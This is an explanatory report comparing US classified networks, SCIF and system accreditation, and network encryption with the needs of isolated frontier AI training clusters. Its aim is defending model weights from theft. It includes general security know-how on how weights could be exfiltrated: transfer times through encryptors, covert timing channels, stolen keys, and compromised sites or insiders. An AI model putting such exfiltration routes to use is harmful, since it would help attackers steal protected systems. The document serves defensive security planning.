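# Classified networks and government clouds as models for isolated AI training

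## Classification, isolation and what a training cluster needs

The United States government keeps its classified information on computers and networks that are separate from the internet and from its everyday office systems. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies run such networks across many sites. The nuclear weapons laboratories run classified supercomputers, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle run isolated versions of their cloud services for government users with security clearances. People who want to protect advanced AI now use these systems as a reference point, because foreign intelligence services have good reason to steal leading models and the government has decades of practice in keeping secrets from those services. How much of that practice applies to AI training depends on what the government designed it to protect and on what a training site needs to work.

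### Levels, compartments and nuclear secrets

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets the rules for most classified information. Information is Confidential if an official can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage, and must choose the lower level in cases of significant doubt. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so a model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers appears to fall outside it, however sensitive the model may be.

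To read a classified document, a person must have a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, meaning that their work requires the information.

Intelligence agencies add another layer of control, called sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees those agencies, defines SCI in *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013) as intelligence that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes and that agencies must keep inside formal access control systems. SCI divides access among people with the same clearance rather than adding a fourth level above Top Secret. Two such people may be approved for different compartments, and neither can then see the other's material. ODNI's *Controlled Access Programs* describes top-level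 control systems that contain compartments, which in turn contain sub-compartments. Staff may handle SCI only on approved computer systems and in accredited rooms called SCI facilities (SCIFs).

Other departments can set up similar special access programs. Obama's order allows one where a statute requires it, or where the threat to specific information is exceptional and the normal access criteria would not protect it. The number of people with access should be "reasonably small".

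Nuclear secrets have their own classification system, based on statute. According to the history *Security Classification of Information*, Congress in 1946 continued the rigid controls of the wartime Manhattan Project and named the protected information Restricted Data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have since removed from the category. The three levels have the same names as in the ordinary system, but the test for Confidential is "undue risk to the common defense and security".

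The larger differences concern defaults. New information that fits the definition counts as Restricted Data until an Energy Department official decides otherwise, and it is never declassified automatically with time, whereas Obama's order forbids indefinite classification. Restricted Data can also include information that private persons generate without a government contract, but the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must make that decision personally and in writing. Obama's order has no equivalent provision for privately generated information, which is why the nuclear system comes up so often in discussions of private AI laboratories.

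### Three degrees of isolation

Complete disconnection is the strictest way to separate a computer system from others. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and that exchange data only by hand, under human control. In its example, a person carries a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. The disk is still a channel between the computers. Stuxnet, a worm that attacked isolated industrial control systems, probably reached them on infected thumb drives, according to TechTarget, a technology publisher.

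The main classified networks span many sites. SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information up to Secret, and JWICS, the network for Top Secret and compartmented intelligence, each connect their sites through encrypted links. Each network is isolated at its outer edge, and users inside that edge exchange data freely over long distances. Where traffic between sites runs over cables and routers that other people also use, only encryption separates the secret traffic from the rest, an arrangement called cryptographic separation.

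Logical separation is weaker still. Customers of an ordinary commercial cloud share buildings, networks and often individual machines. Software, access rules and encryption keep them apart. A classified cloud region, by contrast, has its own data centers on an isolated network, so it belongs in the same category as private networks.

Writers use "air-gapped" both for a disconnected room and for a private network of many sites. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, calls its proposed network air-gapped although it may join several data centers and remote offices through encrypted links. IBM's *What is an air gap?* also applies the term to logical and cloud separation, but concedes that these are less robust than a physical gap. In *logical perimeter*, a glossary entry from the US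 standards agency NIST, the air gap is the place where a person reviews output before it goes on to someone else. The most workable meaning is that no network connection crosses the system's security boundary. This leaves open whether the boundary surrounds one room or forty sites, so calling a system "air-gapped" tells the reader little unless the boundary is also specified.

To steal from a disconnected room, an outsider has to get a person or an object in and out of it. A private network gives the outsider many more places to try, including every site, every encryption device and every user with a terminal, and access to one site may lead to data at another. In return, the operator can work at a distance, which AI developers do all day. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether long-distance links can be made safe against such attackers, even with several encryption devices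 in a row.

### A frontier training cluster in 2026

A frontier training cluster is the linked set of accelerators, storage and network on which a leading developer trains its most capable models. Accelerators are the chips, such as GPUs, that do most of the arithmetic. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defense think tank RUSI, distinguishes the model (its architecture and weights) from the AI system around it, which includes the user interface and the safety filters. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without those filters.

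The best public figures on these sites come from the research organization Epoch AI. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows with about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

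According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), the Indiana site represents $39.3 billion of capital and has the computing power of 818,000 H100s. (The H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022, is the usual unit of comparison.) Its first seven buildings held about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in October 2025. At the same number per building, the eighteen buildings now running would hold roughly 1.3 million. The Texas site has more computing power, about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, and uses less electricity, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). It runs on Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips.

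A site doesn't always correspond to one training run, though, because operators can divide a site among many jobs or spread one cluster over several sites. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Project Rainier, the Amazon cluster to which New Carlisle belongs, extends over three states, unlike most large clusters. A cluster like that could become a private encrypted network, but it could not become a disconnected room without being split up. It is also used for more than training, since Anthropic uses over a million Trainium2 chips both to train its Claude models and to serve them to customers.

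The sites are also growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it projects that one Meta site will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Designers of a secure facility that takes a few years to complete therefore have to plan for a site several times larger than today's largest.

There is no reliable public count of the people with access to such a cluster, and any count would depend on whom it included. Few people may have permission to copy the weights, but many more, such as technicians, administrators and engineers who run jobs, can reach the machines that process them, in person or over the network. Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle and Oracle owns those at Abilene, so each site involves staff from at least one company besides the AI developer.

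Developers of closed models rarely publish the size of the weights either. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) put frontier models in the terabytes and expected substantial growth. The size is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, so a model with two trillion parameters at two bytes each would take up four terabytes. A thief would need about nine hours to send that out at one gigabit per second. RAND says the size helps defenders, who have more chance of noticing or blocking the transfer. But four terabytes also fit on a single commercial solid-state drive.

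### What an attacker would want

The weights are the first priority because they contain the results of nearly all the expensive work that goes into a model. RAND argues that a rival would need the same computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements to reproduce them, but could use stolen weights with only enough hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

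Thiergart and colleagues name further targets. An attacker could steal research and software that would help build a comparable model, or collect the model's outputs and train an imitation on them. An attacker could also tamper with the inputs to plant a hidden flaw. Some attackers may want only to corrupt a rival's model or halt its training.

Research ideas are particularly hard to guard. In a later study, RAND contrasts them with weights, which a company can centralize on secured servers. Algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Limits on outgoing data cannot stop an engineer from remembering how something works, though RAND does not consider the problem hopeless.

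### Documents for people, weights for machines

Classified systems mostly protect documents that many people read. Roos, in an undated article for the History channel's website, puts the number of new classified documents at 90 million a year. The figure may be old, but it indicates the scale. An intelligence report that no analyst reads is useless, so Obama's order requires agencies to make classified information "accessible to the maximum extent possible" to people who qualify. Clearances, compartments and need-to-know are ways of deciding which people to trust with secrets they will then remember.

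A training cluster protects a model's weights, a very large file that exists in many copies and successive versions. Machines use the weights constantly, but hardly anyone needs to look at them. RAND observes that most uses do not require flexible read access to the whole set, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that passes questions in and answers out and makes copying difficult. A cluster could therefore limit human read access more strictly than any intelligence network.

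In other respects the cluster is harder to protect. Its accelerators need the weights whenever they train or run the model, so the secret is spread across thousands of chips in active use. Customers also expect the finished model to be available online, which RAND treats as a constraint on isolation. Weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI.

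The contrast has exceptions on both sides. The nuclear laboratories' supercomputers also process large secret files. An AI developer's research ideas are much like classified documents, so compartments and need-to-know should suit them fairly well. For the weights, limits on how much data can leave the cluster and which programs can run inside it probably matter more.

### What outsiders can know

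The public record on secret systems has systematic gaps. Under Obama's order, officials may classify the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems and installations that relate to national security. They may even classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that meets the test for classification. A serious weakness in JWICS is the kind of fact that would stay secret, so the absence of reported breaches is poor evidence that none took place. Spending figures are also incomplete. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* puts the government's cost of classification in fiscal 2009 at $8.8 billion, which excludes the intelligence agencies. Private clusters are opaque for different reasons. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that Epoch AI had to build from satellite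 images, public permits and other open sources.

Plenty of public evidence remains, but its quality varies widely. Written rules and published architectures show how operators are supposed to build and run a system, but not how well they do it. Contract records give suppliers, dates and spending ceilings, but seldom show what was delivered. Comparing the dates on which a service reached the public cloud and a classified region gives the length of the delay, though not its cause. The nuclear laboratories' machines are operating precedents and the most direct evidence that isolated computing works at a given size. Staffing data cover how many people hold clearances and how long they wait for them. Leak cases are rich in detail but include only the failures that came to light. The law determines what a private company may demand of its employees. There are also design studies for isolated AI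 training, though nobody has yet built one of these designs at frontier scale. Calculations can show whether such a design would fit a one-gigawatt site if the inputs are roughly right.

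## How classified facilities and systems are accredited

Under the written rules, one official accredits the building, formally accepting that its walls, locks and alarms are good enough for a given kind of secret. Another official authorizes the computer system inside it. A data hall needs both approvals before it can process anything classified, and moving from Secret to Top Secret intelligence work means getting both again, usually from different officials. The SL5 draft standard for AI developers draws on these rules.

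Suppose a company plans a new data hall in the United States. It wants to sell computing to the Defense Department for Secret work, and later to an intelligence agency for Top Secret work. It first needs a government sponsor, because a company cannot apply for accreditation on its own.

### Approval for the building

For Secret work, the main regulation is Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which governs companies with classified contracts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) approves the space. A data hall cannot lock thousands of running disks in a safe every evening, as an office can with its secret papers (closed storage), so it needs approval for open storage. DCSA's 15-page form for interim open storage approvals (DCSA, 2022) has fields for the company's prime contract number, the contract's expiry date, the location and the approving field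 office.

Top Secret intelligence usually falls under SCI controls as well, and SCI has to stay in a SCIF. SCIFs are governed by Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). It lets the head of each intelligence agency accredit SCIFs or delegate that power to one named accrediting official. The detailed requirements are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021).

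Before construction begins, the accrediting official has to approve the design concept, the final design and a construction security plan, which sets out how the company will control the building site. A site security manager writes that plan, inspects the work and reports violations within three business days. At the end of construction, the main evidence for accreditation is the Fixed Facility Checklist, which records how the builders made the perimeter, including how they fastened steel mesh to the studs.

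The builders should be US companies employing US citizens. Lawful permanent residents may also work on the site if the official ensures extra precautions are in place. The plan can include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. The rules for sites abroad are much stricter. They cover how builders buy, ship and store materials, and only Americans with clearances may do the finishing work. The chapter on domestic sites has no equivalent rules for materials, so a SCIF in Indiana depends more on inspection than on a controlled supply chain.

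These requirements are a problem for a company that already owns a data hall. Its brick or concrete walls can count toward the standard if they are strong enough, but the company can't go back and vet the people who built them.

### Walls, alarms and leaking signals

A SCIF's perimeter includes its walls, floor, ceiling, doors and windows, and every hole for a pipe or cable. The floor and ceiling must meet the same standards as the walls.

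The basic wall is fairly ordinary, with three layers of plasterboard on metal or wooden studs and sound-absorbing fill. It is enough for open storage if the site has "security in depth", meaning an outer layer of protection such as a fenced compound with a controlled gate, and guards respond to an alarm within 15 minutes. Without that outer layer, the wall needs steel mesh or half-inch plywood, and guards must respond within five minutes. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's rules for overseas sites use these reinforced walls to meet a requirement for five minutes of resistance to forced entry. The walls are meant to delay an intruder until guards arrive, so they are of little use if nobody answers the alarm.

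Soundproofing matters less in a data hall than in an office. The minimum rating is STC 45, according to Adamo Security, which builds SCIFs. At about that level, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't make out the words. Officials can exempt a room's doors from the acoustic standard by declaring the room a non-discussion area.

Power and cooling are harder to fit in. The technical standard calls for as few openings as possible, and any vent or duct opening larger than 96 square inches (8 by 12 inches, for example) generally needs steel bars or a grille, plus an inspection hatch. Electrical supply should enter at a single point. These rules are reasonable for an office, but a large training hall has to remove a lot of heat, and data center operators usually bring in power by more than one route so that a single fault doesn't stop the machines. The accrediting official can approve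 a different method that protects the room equally well, so the conflict can probably be resolved, but someone would have to negotiate this for each hall.

Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio and electrical signals, from which an eavesdropper with the right receiver can sometimes reconstruct data. The government uses the name TEMPEST for both this problem and the measures against it. The measures include foil in the walls, filters on power lines, and non-conducting breaks in metal pipes that would otherwise carry signals outside. A certified TEMPEST technical authority reviews the plans and decides what a site needs. The current standard requires radio shielding, at this specialist's direction, if the equipment's signals would still be too strong at the edge of the "inspectable space", roughly the surrounding area where an eavesdropper could not work unnoticed. A large fenced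 campus helps because signals weaken with distance.

Whether a SCIF must be shielded still depends on the site, although recent accounts disagree. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), an October 2025 law firm alert, described an overhaul of ICD 705 that required shielding in walls, ceilings and doors and would force many existing SCIFs into a complete rebuild. According to a later account, the property firm Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for upgrade plans on May 4, 2026, and the 2021 version of the technical standard remains in force until a revision arrives. The revision may apply to SCIFs that are already accredited, so a company designing a hall today has good reason to shield it even if the site doesn't currently require it.

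### Authorization for the computers

The rules for computer systems consist mostly of controls, individual safeguards such as logging every administrator's actions. *NIST SP 800-53*, the standard federal catalog, contains more than a thousand controls and control enhancements. *CNSSI 1253*, from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), determines which of these a classified system needs.

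The system's owner first rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity (protection from unauthorized changes) and availability, giving each a separate rating of low, moderate or high. Civilian agencies apply the highest of the three ratings to the whole system, whereas CNSSI 1253 keeps them separate. Separate ratings suit a training cluster, because theft of the weights or tampering with them could be a disaster, while a day's outage mostly costs money. The owner could therefore choose strict controls for confidentiality and integrity and lighter ones for availability.

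Under the Defense Department's Risk Management Framework, the system's owner puts the security controls in place, an assessor checks them, and an authorizing official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The official bases this decision on a security plan, the assessor's findings, and a list of unresolved weaknesses with dates for fixing them. A system with known flaws can therefore receive an authorization to operate, typically for up to three years, if the official judges that the mission justifies the risk.

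The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) applies the same accreditation process used for other systems to every AI system run by the department or by a contractor on its behalf. The guide notes that these systems may change while in operation, as owners add training data or new models. It recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least at every re-authorization, in case the outputs require a higher security rating.

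A frontier developer changes its training code every day, and no official could approve each change. The most promising answer is what the guide describes as inheritance, in which a model relies on the controls of the infrastructure underneath it. An official could authorize the accelerators, storage and network once, along with the rules for what may run on them, and each training run could then inherit most of its controls. This would work only while the infrastructure stayed fairly stable, since a new generation of accelerators would need at least a partial reassessment.

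### IL6 and the unofficial IL7

Commercial cloud providers must meet additional Defense Department requirements. The Defense Information Systems Agency reviews a provider and grants a provisional authorization for a given impact level. Each military customer's authorizing official then approves whatever the customer builds on the provider's cloud. The levels in use are 2, 4, 5 and 6, according to Comply Defense's glossary entry *Secure Cloud Computing Architecture*. The first three are for unclassified data of increasing sensitivity, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) is for data classified up to Secret. At IL6 the provider needs infrastructure dedicated to classified work, a facility clearance and cleared staff, and customers connect through SIPRNet instead of the internet.

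There is no published Impact Level 7, but vendors and journalists use "IL7" as shorthand for a cloud that holds Top Secret data. The intelligence agencies normally authorize such a cloud under *ICD 503*, their directive on managing the security risks of information systems. An authorizing official at the sponsoring agency decides whether to approve it, using controls from the same NIST and CNSS documents, and the hardware has to sit in a SCIF. A vendor that advertises "IL7" presumably means an authorization of this kind, but the label doesn't identify which agency granted it or which compartments it covers.

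The company in the example therefore needs a second authorization. The intelligence agency's official can reuse evidence from the Secret assessment wherever the controls are the same, but has to make a new decision about the risk.

### What the Pentagon changed in 2025

In September 2025 the Department of War (2025), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, announced a replacement for the Risk Management Framework. The new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and ten principles, including automation, continuous monitoring and the reuse of assessments. The department said its old process was "overly reliant on static checklists and manual processes" and that this left systems vulnerable and delayed new ones.

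So far the new construct appears to have changed the method more than the requirements. The announcement contains no new catalog of controls. The Department of War's online policy library still lists the instruction that established the old framework, as did a chart of cybersecurity policies updated in November 2025 by CSIAC, a Defense Department information center. Price (2025), in *Understanding the DoD’s New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)*, argues that the key to making the new construct work was already in NIST's guidance for the old framework, which told agencies to manage risk at the organization and mission levels as well as in individual systems.

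A presidential memorandum from June 2026 may matter more. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) makes NIST's standards the minimum for national security systems unless CNSS decides otherwise. It gave CNSS 90 days to review all its policies and instructions, including CNSSI 1253, and another 90, until about December 2026, to rescind or harmonize the ones it picked out. CNSS also had to identify revisions to its cloud security policy. Clouds for compartmented intelligence are partly outside this effort. The memorandum excludes them from its request for recommended cloud settings and leaves the CIA's commercial cloud services to negotiation between the agency and CNSS.

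### Time and cost

The available timelines come from trade sources, which often have a commercial interest, not from government audits. Stolley and colleagues estimate that accreditation alone takes 12 to 18 months. Cushman & Wakefield estimates 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. The two estimates are compatible only if much of the accreditation work happens during construction. This is plausible because the accrediting official reviews the design before building starts.

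The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) says that a space built to ICD 705 costs several times as much as a traditional office. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives an average of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Some SCIFs are large. An accreditation letter released from FBI files covers one of 80,000 square feet, with open storage for fixed disks, under the rules that preceded ICD 705. At Area Development's prices, a SCIF of that size would cost between $28 million and $80 million. Data halls have different needs from offices, so the actual cost could be well outside that range, but it would still be small compared with the capital cost of a site like New Carlisle.

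The delay is probably the larger burden. At the pace Epoch AI has measured, the record for computing power at a single data center grows about sixfold in 18 months. A developer that finished a hall and then waited for permission to use it would be paying for idle accelerators while their advantage over other data centers shrank. Starting the approvals at the design stage avoids some of this delay, but only if the developer knows by then that it wants accreditation.

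### Why agencies repeat each other's checks

Reciprocity, in which one agency accepts another's accreditation, is supposed to prevent duplicate work. ICD 705 requires it for facilities: a SCIF accredited without a waiver must be available to other intelligence agencies. But an agency head can grant waivers where the mission requires them, and in exceptional circumstances can exempt a SCIF from shared use. A SCIF that exceeds the standard also needs a waiver, evidently to stop agencies from adding their own requirements and then refusing to use other agencies' SCIFs.

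Agencies have added their own requirements to the common standard. In July 2023 the Navy made radio shielding compulsory in all its future SCIFs and in renovations, according to Adamo Security, so a room that meets the common standard without shielding could fall short of the Navy's. Accreditation can also involve several layers of rules. A Marine Corps (2024) message on accrediting temporary SCIFs cites at least ten other documents, several from the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's intelligence office. Accreditations can also expire, because a 2022 revision of the intelligence agencies' standard added expiry dates where applicable, according to Adamo Security's *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*.

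For computer systems, the obstacle is more a matter of judgment. The Department of Defense lets each of its organizations set its own tolerance for risk in AI systems and adjust the controls to its mission. One official may have accepted a weakness because the system held little of value, and a second official with more sensitive data would be right to reassess it. Incentives also discourage officials from relying on someone else's assessment. Doing so saves the vendor months of work, but the official takes the blame if the system later fails, whereas the delay from a new assessment falls mostly on the vendor and the users.

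A commercial AI developer would probably face the same problem. If two agencies wanted to use its cluster, the first agency's approval would give the second useful evidence but might not save much time.

### Does accreditation measure paperwork?

Critics argue that accreditation rewards good documents more than good security, and the Pentagon has made much the same complaint about its own framework. *Outpaced*, a paper from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, calls the authorization process a major barrier to getting secure systems to the military quickly, despite decades of attempted reform. For facilities, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, argues that a compliance-based approach is as likely to protect a SCIF too little as too much. It says that ICD 705 was meant to leave room for judgment about each site, and that trying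 to address every vulnerability has raised costs for no benefit.

The objection is weaker for buildings than for software. An inspector can measure how much sound passes through a wall or time the guards' response to an alarm. Some requirements also depend on equipment tests. Under the technical standard, an accrediting official cannot accept an untested lock in place of an approved one, whatever other precautions the site has. An assessor of a computer system can confirm that a control is present and configured correctly, but that does not show whether a skilled attacker could get around it.

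The Pentagon's main reply is continuous monitoring. Under the new construct, automated monitoring starts when a system goes into service, and dashboards and alerts are supposed to show its condition in close to real time. This addresses a serious fault of the old process, in which an assessment could be years out of date while the authorization remained valid. Monitoring helps much less with a flaw that nobody has found, or with a control that works as designed but guards against the wrong threat. For example, an automated check can confirm every hour that a cluster encrypts its disks, but that check would not detect an attacker who takes the weights from the accelerators' memory, where the weights are in use.

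Attacking the system is a better test. The construct includes stress testing before full operation and assessments based on real threats, but the announcement does not specify how skilled the testers must be or what happens if they get in. Test results for classified systems are mostly secret, as are the waivers and the lists of known weaknesses. An outsider who knows the rules and that a hall is accredited can tell what protection officials intended and that one of them accepted the remaining risk, but not how long the hall would withstand attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

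## How SIPRNet and JWICS are kept apart from other networks

Data has to travel between accredited rooms as far apart as Germany and Virginia, but the US government doesn't own a private cable to every site that holds classified information. SIPRNet and JWICS therefore use encryption to keep much of their long-distance traffic separate from other networks.

The Defense Information Systems Agency set up SIPRNet in the mid-1990s to replace the Secret part of an older military network, and still runs it. It works like a private internet, with its own websites, email and chat, and it reaches bases, headquarters, ships, contractors' offices and some civilian agencies. After the WikiLeaks disclosures of 2010, press estimates of the number of people with access ranged from about half a million to more than two million, probably because some counted accounts and others counted everyone whose clearance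 made them eligible.

JWICS dates from the early 1990s. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs it for the intelligence agencies, military intelligence staff and senior officials in other departments. Every user needs a Top Secret clearance and approval for SCI, so JWICS presumably has fewer users than SIPRNet, though probably still hundreds of thousands.

Public knowledge of how SIPRNet and JWICS work comes from security standards, connection rules and manufacturers' specifications. The government restricts network maps, equipment settings and test results.

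### From one terminal to another

When an analyst at a base in Germany emails a Secret report to a colleague in Virginia, the analyst's terminal sits in an approved room and sends the email as unencrypted packets, which anyone with access to that local network could read. Engineers call this side of the network "red".

The packets pass through the site's switches and firewall to an inline network encryptor, a box with one port on the red side and another on the "black" side, where all traffic is encrypted. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for the codes that protect US government secrets, has certified the box for classified use, making it a "Type 1" device. The encryptor identifies the encryptor that serves the destination in Virginia. It then encrypts each entire packet, including the original addresses, and adds an outer address that shows only the encryptor at the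 far end.

Once the packets leave the black port, officials can treat them much like unclassified traffic. They travel over the Defense Department's shared backbone or fiber leased from a telephone company, through routers whose operators may have no clearance. In Virginia the second encryptor checks that nobody has altered the packets, decrypts them and passes them to the local red network. On some routes the traffic also goes through a hub, where one encryptor decrypts it, a SIPRNet router directs it to the next link and another encryptor encrypts it again. The hub holds readable Secret data, so it needs the same protection as the sites at either end.

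JWICS traffic crosses shared lines in the same general way, but with separate encryptors, keys and red networks.

### Keys and conduits

Each encryptor needs secret keys, which NSA produces and distributes through its key management system. At each site, a custodian receives the keys and loads them into the encryptor with a handheld device. The rules require two-person integrity for Top Secret keys, meaning that no one may be alone with them.

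Encryptors can use these keys in two main ways. The simpler way is to load both encryptors with the same secret key in advance and use it until the custodians replace it. The other is to give each encryptor its own credentials and have the pair negotiate a new key for each session using public-key cryptography, which lets two devices agree on a secret over a line that others can watch. Negotiation is much easier to manage across hundreds of sites, and someone who steals one session's key can read only that session. But it relies on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve, which became a serious concern in December 2026.

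Red cables sometimes have to leave the protected area, for example to reach another building on the same base. The operator can install an encryptor at each end or run the cable through a protected distribution system, typically a steel conduit with sealed joints and locked access boxes. Guards inspect the system regularly, and some systems also have sensors that raise an alarm if someone disturbs the line. CNSSI 7003, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems, contains the rules.

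The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter than ordinary SCIF rules, which require such a conduit only for unencrypted traffic. It calls for one for all traffic, encrypted or not, that leaves the protected area from a weight enclave, the inner zone where systems handle model weights directly. This makes sense if the designer doubts that the encryption will last, because a spy who can't reach the cable can't record the traffic to decrypt later.

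### Two commercial layers

Type 1 encryptors are controlled equipment. According to Thiergart and colleagues, only the government and its contractors have access to them, so an AI developer without a government contract would need something else.

NSA already has an alternative for its own customers, called Commercial Solutions for Classified. It lets them protect classified traffic with ordinary commercial products if they encrypt everything twice. An inner device encrypts the red traffic, and an outer device encrypts the result. Both products have to be on NSA's approved list and independent of each other, which usually means they come from different manufacturers. The network between the two devices is called "gray", and traffic on it has only one layer of encryption.

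The second layer is there in case the first has a flaw. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a foreign intelligence service has a working attack on any given product. If the flaws are independent, the chance that it can break both layers is 0.25%. If both manufacturers use the same software library and the flaw is in that library, the chance rises to 5%. The benefit of two layers therefore depends almost entirely on how different the two products are, which is hard to tell from their labels.

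The SL5 draft borrows this idea. It calls for at least two encryptors from different suppliers, one after the other, on every link between facilities. Each must pass validation at Level 3 or higher of FIPS 140-3, the federal standard for testing cryptographic equipment. The draft notes that Type 1 certification is a higher standard and suggests developers may prefer Type 1 devices if the government cooperates.

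### How fast encryptors run

Manufacturers usually rate encryptors by adding the traffic in both directions. General Dynamics rates its TACLANE-10G, a Type 1 device, at 20 gigabits per second, so it can send 10 gigabits per second each way. Viasat's KG-142, also Type 1, is rated at 200 gigabits per second, or 100 each way. Commercial routers can encrypt 400 gigabits per second on a single port, though they aren't necessarily approved for classified traffic.

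These speeds are more than enough for documents and video, and they are also enough to move a model quickly. A four-terabyte set of weights would take about 53 minutes to pass through the slower of the two Type 1 devices and a little over five minutes through the faster one. An encryptor doesn't limit such transfers, because it encrypts whatever arrives from the red side as long as the destination is valid. If an attacker controls a machine at the far site, a fast encrypted link makes theft easier. Links between training sites need much more capacity, and how much depends on how the developer splits up the work.

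### What encryption leaves open

If everything works, someone who taps the shared fiber gets data they can't read, and someone who alters packets in transit only causes the receiving encryptor to discard them. Just one encryptor at each end provides a lot of protection, but several quite different kinds of attack remain.

An observer can still learn something from traffic patterns. The outer addresses show which encryptors are communicating, and the volume and timing show when a site is busy. Operators can hide some of this by sending a constant stream of filler, which uses extra bandwidth. Malicious software on the red side could also send data out by speeding up and slowing down its packets in a pattern that an accomplice on the black side can decode. This channel is probably far too slow for model weights, since four terabytes would take about 10,000 years at 100 bits per second. But a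 256-bit encryption key would take less than three seconds at that rate, and an attacker with the right key can read all the traffic it protects.

Keys can also leak through people. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling key lists for Navy cipher machines to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, and the spy ring he built lasted until 1985. Stolen keys work even against strong ciphers. Electronic distribution has reduced the number of people who handle readable keys, but custodians and the staff of the key management system are still obvious targets.

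A flaw in the encryptor itself could be worse, because the encryptor is the only barrier between red and black. NSA's certification reduces this risk, but outsiders can't tell by how much because the test results are secret and manufacturers don't sell these devices to independent researchers.

Probably the most serious weakness for a large network is that encryption between sites does not protect against a site that is already compromised. In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote two years later that a foreign intelligence agency had put the malicious code on the drive, and that the code spread undetected on both classified and unclassified systems. Encryptors would not have slowed it, because they are meant to carry traffic between approved sites. Firewalls and access rules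 inside the network can limit this kind of spread, but then the separation depends on software again. Encryption between sites also does not stop a user with a valid account from taking material out by hand, as several have done.

### A closed network in one building

All the cables of a physically closed network stay inside the protected building. The network therefore has no black side, the part that carries encrypted traffic outside, and an outsider has no line to tap, traffic to record or encryptor to attack. Apart from stray signals, data gets in or out only if someone carries it, and guards can search people and count disks.

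Confining a network to one building gives little protection against insiders, and it is very inconvenient. Remote staff have to travel to the building, and software updates arrive on disks. Staff who tire of this have an incentive to carry more disks or ask for a connection, and each exception reduces the benefit of isolation. SIPRNet and JWICS exist to get intelligence to commanders on other continents, which a network confined to one building can't do.

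### Moving data between levels

SIPRNet and JWICS are less closed than the term "air-gapped" suggests, because some data has to move between networks of different classification levels through cross-domain devices. The simplest is a data diode, often a fiber link with only a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so data can enter a more secret network but cannot leave by the same link. Sending data from Top Secret down to Secret is riskier and requires a guard, which checks each file against rules on format, labels and content before releasing it. Sometimes a person reviews the file too. Guards work best on simple, predictable data, such as a table of coordinates. A word-processor file has many places to hide information, so a guard may convert it to a simpler format. No filter can reliably recognize every secret that someone has reworded or disguised. NSA sets the security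 requirements for these devices and keeps a list of approved ones. A two-way guard is a network connection across the security boundary, so a network that has one is not strictly air-gapped.

### The findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had independently discovered flaws in some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The flaws are mathematical, so they affect every product that uses the same methods, however well it is built. The companies had already told the US government. They did not name the algorithms. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

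Three days earlier, NSA had urged the owners of national security systems, which include SIPRNet and JWICS, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It also warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can.

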